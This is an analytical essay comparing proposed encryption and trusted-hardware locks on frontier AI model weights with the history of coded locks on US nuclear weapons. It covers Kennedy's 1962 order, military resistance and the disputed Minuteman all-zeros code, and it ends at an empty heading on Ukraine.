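# Cryptographic and Hardware Locks on Frontier AI Models, Judged Against Coded Locks on Nuclear Weapons

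## What a use-control lock does, and what it would lock in AI

A use-control lock lets authorised people operate something dangerous and stops, or at least slows, everybody else. The best-known examples are permissive action links (PALs), the coded devices that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons after a presidential order of 1962. More recently, researchers and companies have proposed locks for frontier AI models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. These proposals rely on cryptography, on features of the chips that run the model, or on changes to the model itself. Nuclear locks have a public record of about sixty years, which makes them the obvious standard for judging the newer ideas, as long as the comparison takes account of what the nuclear locks were meant to do.

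### Use control and the always/never requirement

Official American definitions of use control include delaying unauthorised use as well as preventing it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a manual on weapon safety, defines use control as the measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay unauthorized use of nuclear weapons". The department describes a PAL as a device that needs a coded input before the arming circuitry will work, and says that PALs delay deliberate unauthorised acts. The Department of Energy's *Use Control*, a glossary entry, likewise includes delay ("precluding or delaying") and adds that authorised use has to be timely.

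Coded locks are only one part of use control. The 1996 chapter also includes operating procedures, guards and safety rules. For some systems, crews store a critical component separately until an order arrives. Some warheads carry devices that do more than reject a wrong code. Command disablement lets a person disable critical parts of the warhead, and an active protection system damages those parts automatically when it senses tampering.

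A nuclear weapon must always work when properly ordered and never detonate otherwise. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, reports that insiders call this the "always/never rule". Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, credit the political scientist Peter Feaver with making the dilemma famous. They argue that a state that cares most about "always" may accept a greater risk of unauthorised use, and in the extreme case may build a system that launches after its leaders are dead. A lock strengthens "never", but it also adds a way for a real order to fail, because a code can arrive late or go missing.

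For accidents, the department defines "never" with numerical limits. Before the enabling signals arrive, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per credible accident. These figures do not apply to deliberate misuse. Engineers can estimate how often lightning will produce a particular pattern of electrical pulses, but nobody can estimate a comparable probability that a thief will defeat the lock, because a thief can study it and come back with better tools.

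### Possession, ability, authority and proof

Someone can have a nuclear weapon but be unable to set it off. Arguments about locks tend to conflate four things that may be held by four different people.

Possession means having the object. Under the definition in the Department of Energy's *Deliberate Unauthorized Use (DUU)*, theft of a nuclear explosive is a failure in its own right, whether or not the thief could detonate it. Physical ability is the capacity to make the thing work. Authority is the legal or political right to order its use, and Lewis and Tertrais point out that in most nuclear-armed states it is held at a much higher level than ability. The American president alone may order a nuclear strike but cannot carry one out without a chain of officers and crews, who have the ability but not the authority. A two-person rule limits ability by splitting the action, or even a single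 code, between people who would have to conspire.

The fourth thing is proof that an order is genuine. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authentication codes, which show that the person giving an order is entitled to give it, from enabling codes, which unlock a missile or a warhead. An authentication code is for a person, who could in principle disobey a valid order or act without one, while an enabling code works on a machine. Official usage does not always follow this distinction. The Department of Defense handbook uses "authorization code" for a code that a bomber's pre-arming circuit requires, which would be an enabling code in Lewis and Tertrais's terms.

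NATO's arrangements separate possession of a nuclear weapon from the means of delivering it. American custodial units hold the weapons that allied forces would deliver. The custodial unit hands a weapon over only when a valid order has come down both the American and the NATO chains, so the ally may own the aircraft and employ the pilot for years without possessing the bomb. These controls do not test whether an order is wise. A PAL opens for anyone who enters the right code, and a lock on an AI model would likewise give no protection against the people who legitimately hold its key.

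### What there is to lock in an AI model

Training an AI model produces its weights, an enormous set of numbers that encode what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, puts the storage size of frontier models in the terabytes and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the report, someone who steals the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. The report estimates that the computing power costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The architecture is the plan of the calculation that uses the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights' structure.

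Proposals for locks concentrate on the weights because they hold the result of all the money spent on training in one digital artefact, which an owner can isolate and guard. The know-how behind the training is much harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes it as scattered across source code, documents and people's heads, with some of it small enough to pass on in a brief conversation.

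The four nuclear distinctions apply fairly well to AI. Possessing a model means holding a copy of its weights. The ability to use it also requires suitable computers and, if the weights are encrypted, the key. Authority to use it comes from law, contract or the developer's own rules, and proof that a request is genuine is usually a digital signature.

### Keys, signatures and sealed processors

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can restore it. Data can be at rest in storage, in transit across a network, or in use by a processor. Encryption at rest and in transit is now common, while protection in use is newer and harder, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Processors ordinarily work on unencrypted data, so while a model is answering a question, its weights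 are unencrypted in the machine's memory, and whoever controls the machine can in principle read them.

A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a message using a private key, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a proper signature verifies where the message came from, that nobody has altered it, and that the signer cannot plausibly disown it. It cannot show that the signer had the right to give the order, or that nobody had stolen the private key.

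The usual way to protect data in use is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. Software elsewhere on the machine, including the operating system, cannot inspect or tamper with what happens inside it. Running work this way is called confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, asks for assurance that outsiders cannot view or change the data, or change the code.

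Attestation gives a remote party some reason to believe that the sealed environment exists and contains the right program. *RFC 9334*, an architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, divides attestation among three roles. The device (the "attester") produces signed evidence about its hardware and software. A "verifier" compares that evidence with known good values and a policy. A "relying party" then decides what to allow. The evidence builds up in layers as the machine starts. Code in read-only memory measures the next program before running it, that program measures the one after, and so on. Trust in the lowest layer rests on the manufacturer's word.

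In one of their examples, a manufacturer sells a device with an encrypted AI model already on it and wants to keep even the buyer from seeing the model's details. The device attests to the manufacturer's server, which sends the decryption key if the check succeeds. This process, called key release, is the basis of most hardware locks for weights. Its closest nuclear counterpart is probably the trajectory-sensing subsystem rather than the PAL. The Department of Defense handbook says this subsystem keeps the arming circuit from functioning until the weapon experiences the conditions of its own delivery system. Both mechanisms make operation depend on surroundings without establishing who gave the order.

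The consortium's stated goal for a sealed processor is to make intrusion economically or logically unviable. It concedes that there is no "absolute security" and that states may weigh the costs differently. Its scope includes simpler physical attacks, such as monitoring the connections to memory, but excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip and tampering during manufacture. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging about current products. It reports that makers of server chips have given up resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed and capacity, so the cloud company has to guard the building. It adds that the attestation protocol would not stop a chipmaker and a spy agency from colluding to produce valid attestations for a fake environment. This account is more recent than the consortium's and a better guide to the hardware now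 on sale.

Specialists regard the job as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank the most important tasks. Confidential computing for model weights and other key components came fourth, and a purpose-built tamper-proof module for weights came eighth.

### Which attacker

A lock's strength depends on who is trying to break it. RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

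| Level | Attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can run over 100 times a year |
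| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states put first |

The wording is more cautious at level 5. Systems at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" thwart their attackers, whereas one "could plausibly" claim that a level 5 system thwarts most of them. Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, level 4 requires four, and level 5 requires eight. Confidential computing first appears at level 4. In 2024 RAND judged level 5 to be out of reach. Level 5 also creates a commercial version of the always/never dilemma, because an organisation at that level has to put security well ahead of availability while its customers expect the model to answer at any hour.

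*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force, describes the top attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants to make level 5 attainable by 2028 or 2029. Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about whether such an attacker can be stopped. Some thought level 3 measures were enough against every attacker, and others thought no system would seriously hinder an operation of the highest class.

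The scale measures how well a developer protects the model's weights from theft, but not how well the developer stops a paying customer from misusing the model.

### A whole model or one capability

A lock on a whole model makes the weights useless to anyone without the key. A lock on a capability blocks only a dangerous skill, such as helping to design a pathogen, for users who have not shown that they are entitled to it, while everyone can still use the model for tasks such as translation and writing software. Nuclear weapons don't need this selectivity, because their only function is the dangerous one.

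Developers can restrict a capability from outside the weights by filtering requests to their own servers and monitoring what users do. This works only while the model stays on those servers. RAND warns that attackers who hold the weights can abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring", and the US Commerce Department's NTIA also found that running a model locally limits the capacity to monitor its misuse. These restrictions therefore depend on a whole-model lock. Developers could instead build the capability lock into the weights. A stolen copy would then still contain the lock, but the thief could alter the weights that form it.

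### One object or many copies

The main difference between a warhead and model weights is that a warhead is a single object that can disable itself, while weights are a file that anyone who can read it can copy. A thief who copies weights, unlike one who takes a warhead, leaves the original in place and still working, and destroying one copy does not affect the others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) classes trained models among goods that are easy to share and that one party can use without depriving another, which makes them inherently hard to control. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, and sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public.

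Delay is also less useful when the stolen object can be copied. The Pentagon's security standard for nuclear weapons calls for denying access and, if that fails, regaining control immediately. A PAL that holds for some hours is useful because it gives armed responders time to recover the weapon. Nobody can recapture a file, so the thief of an encrypted model can work on it undisturbed for years, perhaps starting before the owner notices the loss. Delay keeps some commercial value because newer models soon overtake an old one, but a model that could help to make a pathogen does not become harmless with age.

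The defender has two advantages. Files of several terabytes are awkward to smuggle out, so owners can watch for large transfers or throttle the connection. The chips that run the models are also physical goods that suppliers can withhold, which Sastry and colleagues give as a central reason to govern AI through its hardware. Weights that open only inside particular chips would share some of this second advantage, because using them would require those chips. Unlike warheads, they could also all be disabled at once. If no plain copy exists anywhere, destroying every copy of the key disables every encrypted copy, including the stolen ones and the owner's own.

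Different kinds of evidence about locks deserve different degrees of trust. Archives and testimony can establish what officials ordered and what crews did with nuclear locks, within the limits of secrecy and memory. A cryptographic proof covers every attacker who fits its assumptions and no others. An engineering design shows that the parts might work together, but not that anyone has built them. An experiment shows how one lock fared against the attacks its testers tried. Companies' practices show what they find workable, and policies show what governments will demand or accept, but neither tests how long a lock would hold.

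## Why the US military resisted coded locks

In November and December 1960, a group from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, toured the NATO bases where allied crews stood ready to deliver American nuclear weapons. US law required the United States to keep possession of those weapons. Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, later told a closed committee hearing (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962) that the Americans he saw there had only "a token custody". He said the Americans had, for all practical purposes, turned the weapons over to the allies.

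The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* describes one such base, in a country whose name censors have removed. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, briefed Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, about it a month after Kennedy took office. Two allied fighter-bombers sat loaded with nuclear weapons, ready to take off within five minutes. One American officer waited by a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Four guards stood outside a fence around the aircraft, and inside it a single American serviceman had custody of both weapons. Little would have stopped the allies from leaving with the bombs. Wiesner concluded that the US military had been operating illegally. In a story that circulated later, a young sentry at a German or Turkish airfield told visitors that he would shoot the pilot of any aircraft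 that took off without permission, and one of them, Harold Agnew, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

Agnew ran the weapons division at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that designed American warheads, and had joined the tour as its scientific adviser. The idea he brought to the custody problem came from work on preventing accidents. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history by an engineer at the laboratory that built the weapons' electrical systems, traces it to a routine briefing in 1960. Two Sandia engineers showed Agnew a switch that could make demolition charges safer. A demolition charge sits still, so it cannot use the trajectory sensing that keeps a missile warhead safe until it flies. Sandia's switch instead closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon.

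Agnew saw that the pulses could also be kept secret. If only Americans knew them, an ally could take the bomb but not arm it. Stevens, who took no part in these events and relied on documents and conversations, says Agnew made the connection after he came home, but Holifield remembered him raising it during the trip. The committee put the proposal in its report to the President and sent a copy to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in February 1961. Holifield said the purpose was to give Americans a master control against the seizure of weapons or a "Colonel's Revolt". He was thinking of unstable allied governments and communist infiltration, not of American officers.

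### The Chiefs' objection

The armed services had only recently won control of the stockpile. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a history of custody sent to Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, describes how the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave up its claim step by step during the 1950s. By fiscal 1961 the AEC was due to hold less than 10 per cent of the weapons. A coded lock would return some control to civilians, who would decide who received the code.

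In March 1961 Marvin Stern, a research official at the Pentagon, proposed an "interlock" that would keep a weapon in a safe state until someone with the key released it. The Joint Chiefs replied in a paper about two months later. John Pender, a government lawyer, criticised the Chiefs' paper in the State Department memorandum *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961). The released scan of the memorandum lacks the Pentagon papers once attached to it, so it preserves the Chiefs' argument only in Pender's quotations and summary.

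The Chiefs started from the premise that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and concluded that the existing arrangements were satisfactory and needed no change. Pender also found them suspicious of anything that might let someone bypass the established chain of command. He could see why a lock would worry them, because an electronic one, taken to its logical conclusion, would let the President personally control the final arming of a weapon. The Chiefs accepted that law, alliance politics and trust within NATO had to be weighed against readiness, but they considered this mainly a military decision. Pender wanted the military to state what readiness required, other departments to judge what sacrifices were acceptable in their own fields, and the President to settle any disagreement.

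He called the Chiefs' premise a false issue, and the engineering supports him only in part. Stevens explains that a switch meant to prevent accidents should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way, while a switch meant to prevent unauthorised use should close as soon as practicable after a genuine order, so that the crew is ready in time. One switch cannot do both, and Sandia insisted on separate hardware. Even so, adding a lock does not necessarily slow a unit down. Pender pointed out that if the launch officer could see the weapon being armed remotely, the arming could itself serve as his final warning or his order to fire, which would help units whose communications were too poor to bring timely instructions.

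The underlying disagreement was about officers who had lost touch with their superiors. Pender was most disturbed by the impression throughout the Chiefs' paper that field commanders would fire almost automatically if they thought they were under attack. Stern told Acheson that he had met the same attitude in the strategic forces. The military did not worry that an enemy might destroy the top command before it could give an order, because aircraft commanders would "know what to do as loyal Americans". The Chiefs believed this freedom to act helped guarantee that the weapons would always work when needed. Stern answered that scattered attacks would miss many targets, and that a crew might mistake a nuclear accident for the start of a war.

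General Lyman Lemnitzer, the Chiefs' chairman, told Holifield's committee in September 1962 that locks were useful where foreign personnel might get hold of a weapon. But he warned that communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous, and that the loss of one headquarters could leave American troops with weapons they could not fire. A device rushed into service could leave those troops "disarmed in effect". The committee's own inspectors had found a base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris, which supported his concern about communications. The transcript is good evidence of his considered view, because he personally approved the corrections to it five weeks later. Chip makers now raise a related objection to switches that could disable their customers' machines.

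Military opinion varied, and the resistance came partly from a preference for guards and orders over hardware. Stevens lists three high-level studies from 1961 and early 1962, some of which recommended no lock of any kind on the grounds that physical security was enough. General Earle Partridge, who led one of them, took a middle position. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of commentary on the declassified papers, his report found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control. But it recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces, and asked the AEC and the Pentagon to give priority to locks. At the time, commanders had instructions not to fire without specific authority from the American commander in Europe.

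During these studies, the engineers called their device a "Prescribed Action Link" until the services insisted on "Permissive Action Link". The new name kept the initials PAL but no longer suggested that someone else would prescribe what a commander could do. Stevens treats the change as a sign of how contentious the argument between civilians and the military had become.

### Wiesner's memorandum

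Kennedy asked Wiesner what locks were available, how fast the AEC could install them and what they would cost. Wiesner's answer, dated 29 May 1962, accompanies the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He listed four possible objectives for a lock, in order of technical difficulty:

1. to guard against an individual psychotic;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
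3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in high tension or combat;
4. to make a weapon unusable by an organised group or a foreign power that seized it by force.

Existing measures already gave some protection against a disturbed individual, and Wiesner thought the proposed locks would make that protection "probably decisive". He was more cautious about troops under stress, saying only that the locks would "certainly deter" them. He did not review the legal and political requirements. Protection against forcible seizure was not yet possible, because it required a weapon that would destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one.

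That last admission matters for any comparison with AI, because a thief with a copy of a model's weights is in the same position as Wiesner's foreign power. The locks that Kennedy was about to order are therefore a precedent for restraining people inside an organisation, or allies with brief access, but not for defeating a capable thief.

Work went ahead on the harder problem of protecting weapons against bypass, although there was little demand from its intended users. Stevens reports that the Livermore laboratory began developing a system for this and that the AEC moved the work to Sandia in 1963. By mid-1965 Sandia had completed its development projects, shelved the technology until a customer appeared and disbanded the teams. The first locks also needed testing against the simpler threat that someone might discover the code. Specialists at a National Security Agency facility failed to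 find it after about two weeks with a prototype, but a Sandia engineer with access to the hardware later succeeded.

Wiesner conceded that the available equipment had shortcomings. The AEC proposed an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number for most aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would get mechanical combination locks as an interim measure. For those bombs, and for artillery shells and short-range missiles, crews would keep a plug that the weapon needed in a safe that could destroy its contents. The Davy Crockett, the smallest battlefield weapon, would have no lock because it was so small and might be so far forward.

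He then set out five programmes of increasing scope.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Installation complete | Total cost | Spending in fiscal 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy; bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert, four per squadron | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
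| III | The same, with the British exception removed | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| IV | All weapons for allied forces, and US weapons dispersed to NATO, except those on US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
| V | All of these, with US weapons in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

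The machine-read text published with the declassified copy garbles the costs, so the table gives the most likely reading of each. Only the largest total is supported by another source. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy recorded that the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million.

Wiesner answered the military's main worry by separating the lock from the means of sending the code. He argued that the mechanism was simple and would not make the weapon itself less reliable. A weapon would be useless if its code never arrived, but he called that "a communication and management problem". Any system of central control already needs a way to send the order to fire, and in the simplest arrangement the code could go by the same route. This reply is sound but limited, since it would not have reassured a commander who depended on a civilian telephone line.

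Wiesner's further answer to that commander was that officials could give the codes to any level of command, including the American custodial officer who sat with the weapon in the field. Releasing them in an emergency would restore the readiness, and the degree of control, that existed before the locks. Kennedy could therefore buy the locks at once and settle later who should hold the codes, a choice that would determine whether the locks imposed strict presidential control or hardly any.

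### Kennedy's order and what commanders gained

Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum No. 160 on 6 June 1962 and chose the widest of the five options. He committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons already sent to NATO commands or due to be sent there, whether American or allied forces would use them. He told the secretary of defence to consult the secretary of state about the political problems of treating American and allied weapons alike or differently, and then to submit a schedule. He also told the AEC to urgently study more advanced devices.

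The order went further than its first sponsors wanted. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee had not expected locks on weapons aboard American ships and under sole American control, where they might cause delay for no benefit. Its members had written to Kennedy to say so, and they wanted some operational experience before the military fitted the devices to every system. Holifield had also heard White House, Pentagon and State Department officials argue for uniform treatment within the alliance. He and Lemnitzer both rejected that principle and agreed, in effect, that locks should guard against foreigners. Kennedy's order also covered American units, whose conduct under stress was one of Wiesner's reasons for wanting locks.

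In exchange for accepting locks, the military gained freedom to move weapons. The National Security Archive, a research library that publishes declassified documents, records that Kennedy and Bundy had stopped the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way. Officers who wanted weapons deployed forward therefore had a reason to accept locks. Weapons concentrated at a few storage sites are an easy target, while weapons spread among many units are harder to destroy or capture at once but also harder to supervise. Locks let commanders send weapons out in a crisis while the government keeps the codes. Later accounts of the programme give this as the argument that finally persuaded the military.

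The documents from 1962 give clearer evidence of the bargain than of persuasion. Three months after Kennedy's order, Lemnitzer was still asking for caution, and Stevens describes "extreme resentment" among some of the military people who had to use the new equipment. They had grounds for complaint, because the portable code equipment's batteries and chargers were proving unreliable. Sandia sent two engineers to Europe to work through the faults with the troops, which eased some of the ill feeling. The lesson for AI locks is that Kennedy's order secured the money quickly, but the operators became more willing to accept the locks when the locks let them do something the government had previously refused to allow.

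### How long installation took

The government planned to finish installing the locks in August 1964, under the option Kennedy chose. Even Wiesner's quickest and smallest option would have taken until June 1963, so some secondary accounts are wrong to say that the government had finished in 1962.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came too early for the programme to help much. The military had some locks in place by then, but none on the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which were among the weapons Wiesner had listed for the smallest programme. Kennedy had to rely on written orders. The History News Network recounts that he asked Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, for a new order that nobody fire the nuclear missiles without Washington's knowledge, in case the Soviet Union struck them in reprisal for an attack on Cuba. Nitze reported that the Chiefs objected because it would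 compromise their standing instructions. Kennedy insisted, and the American commander in Turkey received orders to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the President's explicit permission.

Officials were still pushing the programme the following spring, when the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it the highest national priority. In August the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for long-range missiles based in the United States until a feasibility report was ready. The disputed story of an all-zeros code is about those missiles' silos. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, a catalogue of records on presidential control, lists a July 1964 letter to Bundy about a "modified installation" of PALs on various weapons, so the Pentagon was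 evidently still revising the programme a month before it was due to end.

The resistance continued for another decade. In the summer of 1974, fighting broke out between two NATO allies, presumably Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. The American secretary of defence then learned that many of the tactical weapons in the region had no PALs, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted the weapons. This was very nearly the danger that Holifield's group had described in 1960. It took about two more years to finish installing the PALs.

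Even then, "complete" coverage included some basic devices. In 1981, mechanical locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe, although Wiesner had recommended them only as a stopgap until engineers produced something better. The military counted several generations of device as PALs, so knowing that every weapon had one tells us little about how well the weapons were protected.

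The evidence is better for 1961 and 1962 than for the 1970s. The released papers from 1961 and 1962 record officials' motives in their own words and the exact dates of their decisions, though censors removed some details, including the name of the base that alarmed Wiesner. These papers are enough to establish why Kennedy wanted locks and when he ordered them. The history of the 1970s relies on accounts published later, and most of the information needed to check them is secret, such as which units had which locks in a given year and how well the locks resisted a skilled attacker. Only engineers with access to the weapons could judge whether the locks would have held, and very little of their work is public.

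### The Navy and Britain

The US Navy was largely exempt from the system for decades. Since Kennedy's chosen option had included the bombs of carrier aircraft in European waters, the exemption must have developed after his order. Defenders of the exemption argued that a thief would have great difficulty capturing a weapon aboard a warship at sea, and that no foreign personnel had custody of it there. They also argued that radio contact with submarines was uncertain, so a missile that needed a code from shore might be useless when its crew received a valid order to fire. The first two reasons no longer applied once the Navy brought a weapon ashore, and some weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, had PALs that came into use then.

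The Navy relied on procedure at sea, where a submarine could launch its missiles only with several different keys and the participation of most of the crew. This protects strongly against one disturbed officer and requires no message from shore beyond the launch order. It is much weaker against a captain who has persuaded the crew that a war has begun, the sort of case Wiesner meant when he wrote of forces under high tension. The Navy eventually accepted a coded control on its submarines, after concern about insiders had led to similar controls on bombers and land-based missiles.

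Britain went further and fitted no PALs to the weapons it owned. The government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, pressed for them in 1966, but the Royal Navy replied that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. Britain relied instead on selection, discipline and a rule requiring more than one person to act. The practical argument against PALs resembled the US Navy's. A small submarine force has to be able to retaliate after an attack has destroyed the government and its transmitters, and it could not do so if it lacked the code.

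The British argument depends on trust in a particular set of officers and in the state behind them. American politicians did not trust every ally that much. At the hearing in September 1962, Holifield brought up the recent attack on President de Gaulle's car, in which a bullet had passed within inches of his head. He warned Lemnitzer to think about who might control France, and any nuclear weapons or secrets the United States had given it, once de Gaulle was gone.

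## Disputed cases from Minuteman silos and Ukraine

A long dispute about American nuclear locks began with an essay by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, which the United States keeps in underground silos. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) claimed that the missiles had coded locks for years, but that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the missiles, had set the locks to all zeros and every crew knew the combination. According to Blair, SAC officers worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying a real order. He dated the first working locks to 1977.

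A month before the essay appeared, Blair told Robert McNamara, secretary of defence under Kennedy and Johnson, about the zeros. McNamara had just assured him that he had personally seen to the installation of the locks, and he responded, "Who the hell authorized that?" If Blair reported the exchange accurately, McNamara had trusted the locks for decades without knowing how their operators had set them.

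### What the Minuteman manuals show

Firing a Minuteman takes two steps. Crews first enable the missile, which an officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares to cocking a pistol, and then cast "launch votes" to fire it. Blair's claim concerns the enabling step. In each underground launch centre, a panel with eight small numbered wheels supplied the code for the enabling command, and the crew's launch keys had no effect until the missile received that command.

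Blair calls this a permissive action link (PAL), but unlike the PALs in Europe, it was in the launch centre rather than the weapon. It could stop a crew, or intruders who had captured the launch centre, from firing a missile, but it did not protect a warhead removed from its silo.

The story returned to the press in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which relays the reply seen by the magazine Foreign Policy. The website Commonplace Facts (2020) quotes more of the reply, in which the Air Force explained that crews fire the missiles with codes that the launch centres do not store.

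In a rebuttal, Blair (2015) presented three documents. In the June 1973 crew manual, the wheels were to be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". In its launch checklist, a crew member turned a switch on the panel, with no earlier step for dialling in a code. The March 1978 manual has a different normal setting and a new step, in which the crew inserts an unlock code before turning the switch. The third document is SAC's own history of 1977, now declassified, in which its historians wrote that SAC needed to end each launch control centre's (LCC's) "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code from the LCC".

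These documents establish the most important part of Blair's claim, that until 1977 a crew needed no code from outside to enable its missiles. The SAC history is the strongest evidence of the three because SAC finished it in 1978, long before the argument started, and had no reason to help Blair. The code must have been in the room before anyone could remove it. According to Blair, the Air Force's reply to Congress described the later procedure as if it had applied throughout the 1970s, and pictured the new panel without mentioning that SAC had replaced the old one.

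The evidence for the eight zeros is a little weaker. The 1973 manual gives zeros as the normal setting, and Blair infers from the missing step in the checklist that crews left the dials at zero for a launch. He adds that he and thousands of other former crew members can confirm it. But in another passage he quotes, turning the switch makes a "secure code" available for the enabling command. Perhaps the equipment stored that code, and the zeros meant only that nobody had dialled anything. The Air Force's sentence would then be literally true but still mislead Congress, because the crew could turn the switch whether or not the code was all zeros.

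Some versions of the story go further than the evidence. Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, dates Blair's service as a launch officer to 1972–74, so Blair could not have seen what happened in the 1960s. According to the press reports that prompted the committee's question, the zeros were in use from 1962. But Kennedy's order of that year covered weapons sent to NATO commands, and in August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report on locks for Minuteman. Nobody had decided to install the locks in 1962, so SAC could not have been defeating them that year. Blair's explanation fits what the Joint Chiefs wrote about readiness in 1961, but the quoted documents do not establish who chose the setting or why.

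Blair was a campaigner who went on to found Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, so he has an interest in the matter. The Air Force has an interest too, since it was defending its record to the committee that oversees it. Blair also cites a 1962 checklist in which the Air Force told crews that a particular alarm meant a missile had already met about half the conditions for launch, and that one more error or malfunction could start a countdown. He adds a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013. This material may cast doubt on the Air Force's general candour about safety, but it is irrelevant to the code. His case about the lock is convincing because he quotes manuals and a history that other people wrote for other purposes.

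One case like this is enough to show that installing a lock on a weapon does not guarantee that the lock protects it. An inspector who checked only for the panels would have found them in place. We cannot tell from this case how often operators neutralise their locks, because it came to light through one unusually persistent former officer, and other cases may never have been discovered. For AI, this suggests checking both whether a data centre's operators have encrypted a model and where they keep the key.

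### Rivet Save

SAC changed the panels as part of Rivet Save, a programme to save money on crews. SAC wanted fewer missile officers, so each would be on duty more often, and in return it proposed to let them sleep during a shift. Nuclear Companion, a website on the history of nuclear forces, reports that the programme cut the number of Minuteman crew members by a third and shortened a tour of duty from 36 hours to 24, with one of the two officers resting inside the launch centre.

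The National Park Service describes the same change at Ellsworth Air Force Base, where crews had worked tours of 36 to 40 hours, alternating between shifts underground and rest on the surface. In July 1977 they moved to a single 24-hour shift. Craig Manson, a former missile officer, remembered the old system as "really draining". He also recalled that officers were not supposed to sleep while underground. Blair says they slept anyway and that the Air Force ignored it.

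Sleep mattered because the existing protection, the two-man rule, depended on two qualified people watching each other. An officer whose partner was asleep was effectively alone with equipment that could enable the missiles. According to SAC's historians, SAC first took the enabling code out of the launch centre, then installed a new panel that could enable a missile only after the crew received an unlock code in the message ordering the launch. A later Los Angeles Times article, *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers*, likewise says that crews had to dial a 16-digit code they did not hold before their keys would work.

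General Lemnitzer had warned Congress in 1962 that a communications failure could leave a crew unable to fire. SAC had used a weak lock for years to avoid that risk, but accepted it with the new panel, when a strong lock would let it employ fewer people. Military resistance to locks therefore depended partly on staffing costs.

Blair's two accounts differ on what caused the change. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, he lobbied it, directly and through Congress, to consider the risk of terrorists seizing a launch centre. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article urging SAC to activate the locks. His 2004 essay follows its mention of that article with "The locks were activated in 1977", suggesting that the two were connected. In 2015 he gave the crew savings as the reason and quoted the SAC history in support. Blair's lobbying may have helped, but the later account is better founded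 because SAC's historians gave the sleeping crew member as the reason for the new equipment.

### Ukraine's inherited missiles

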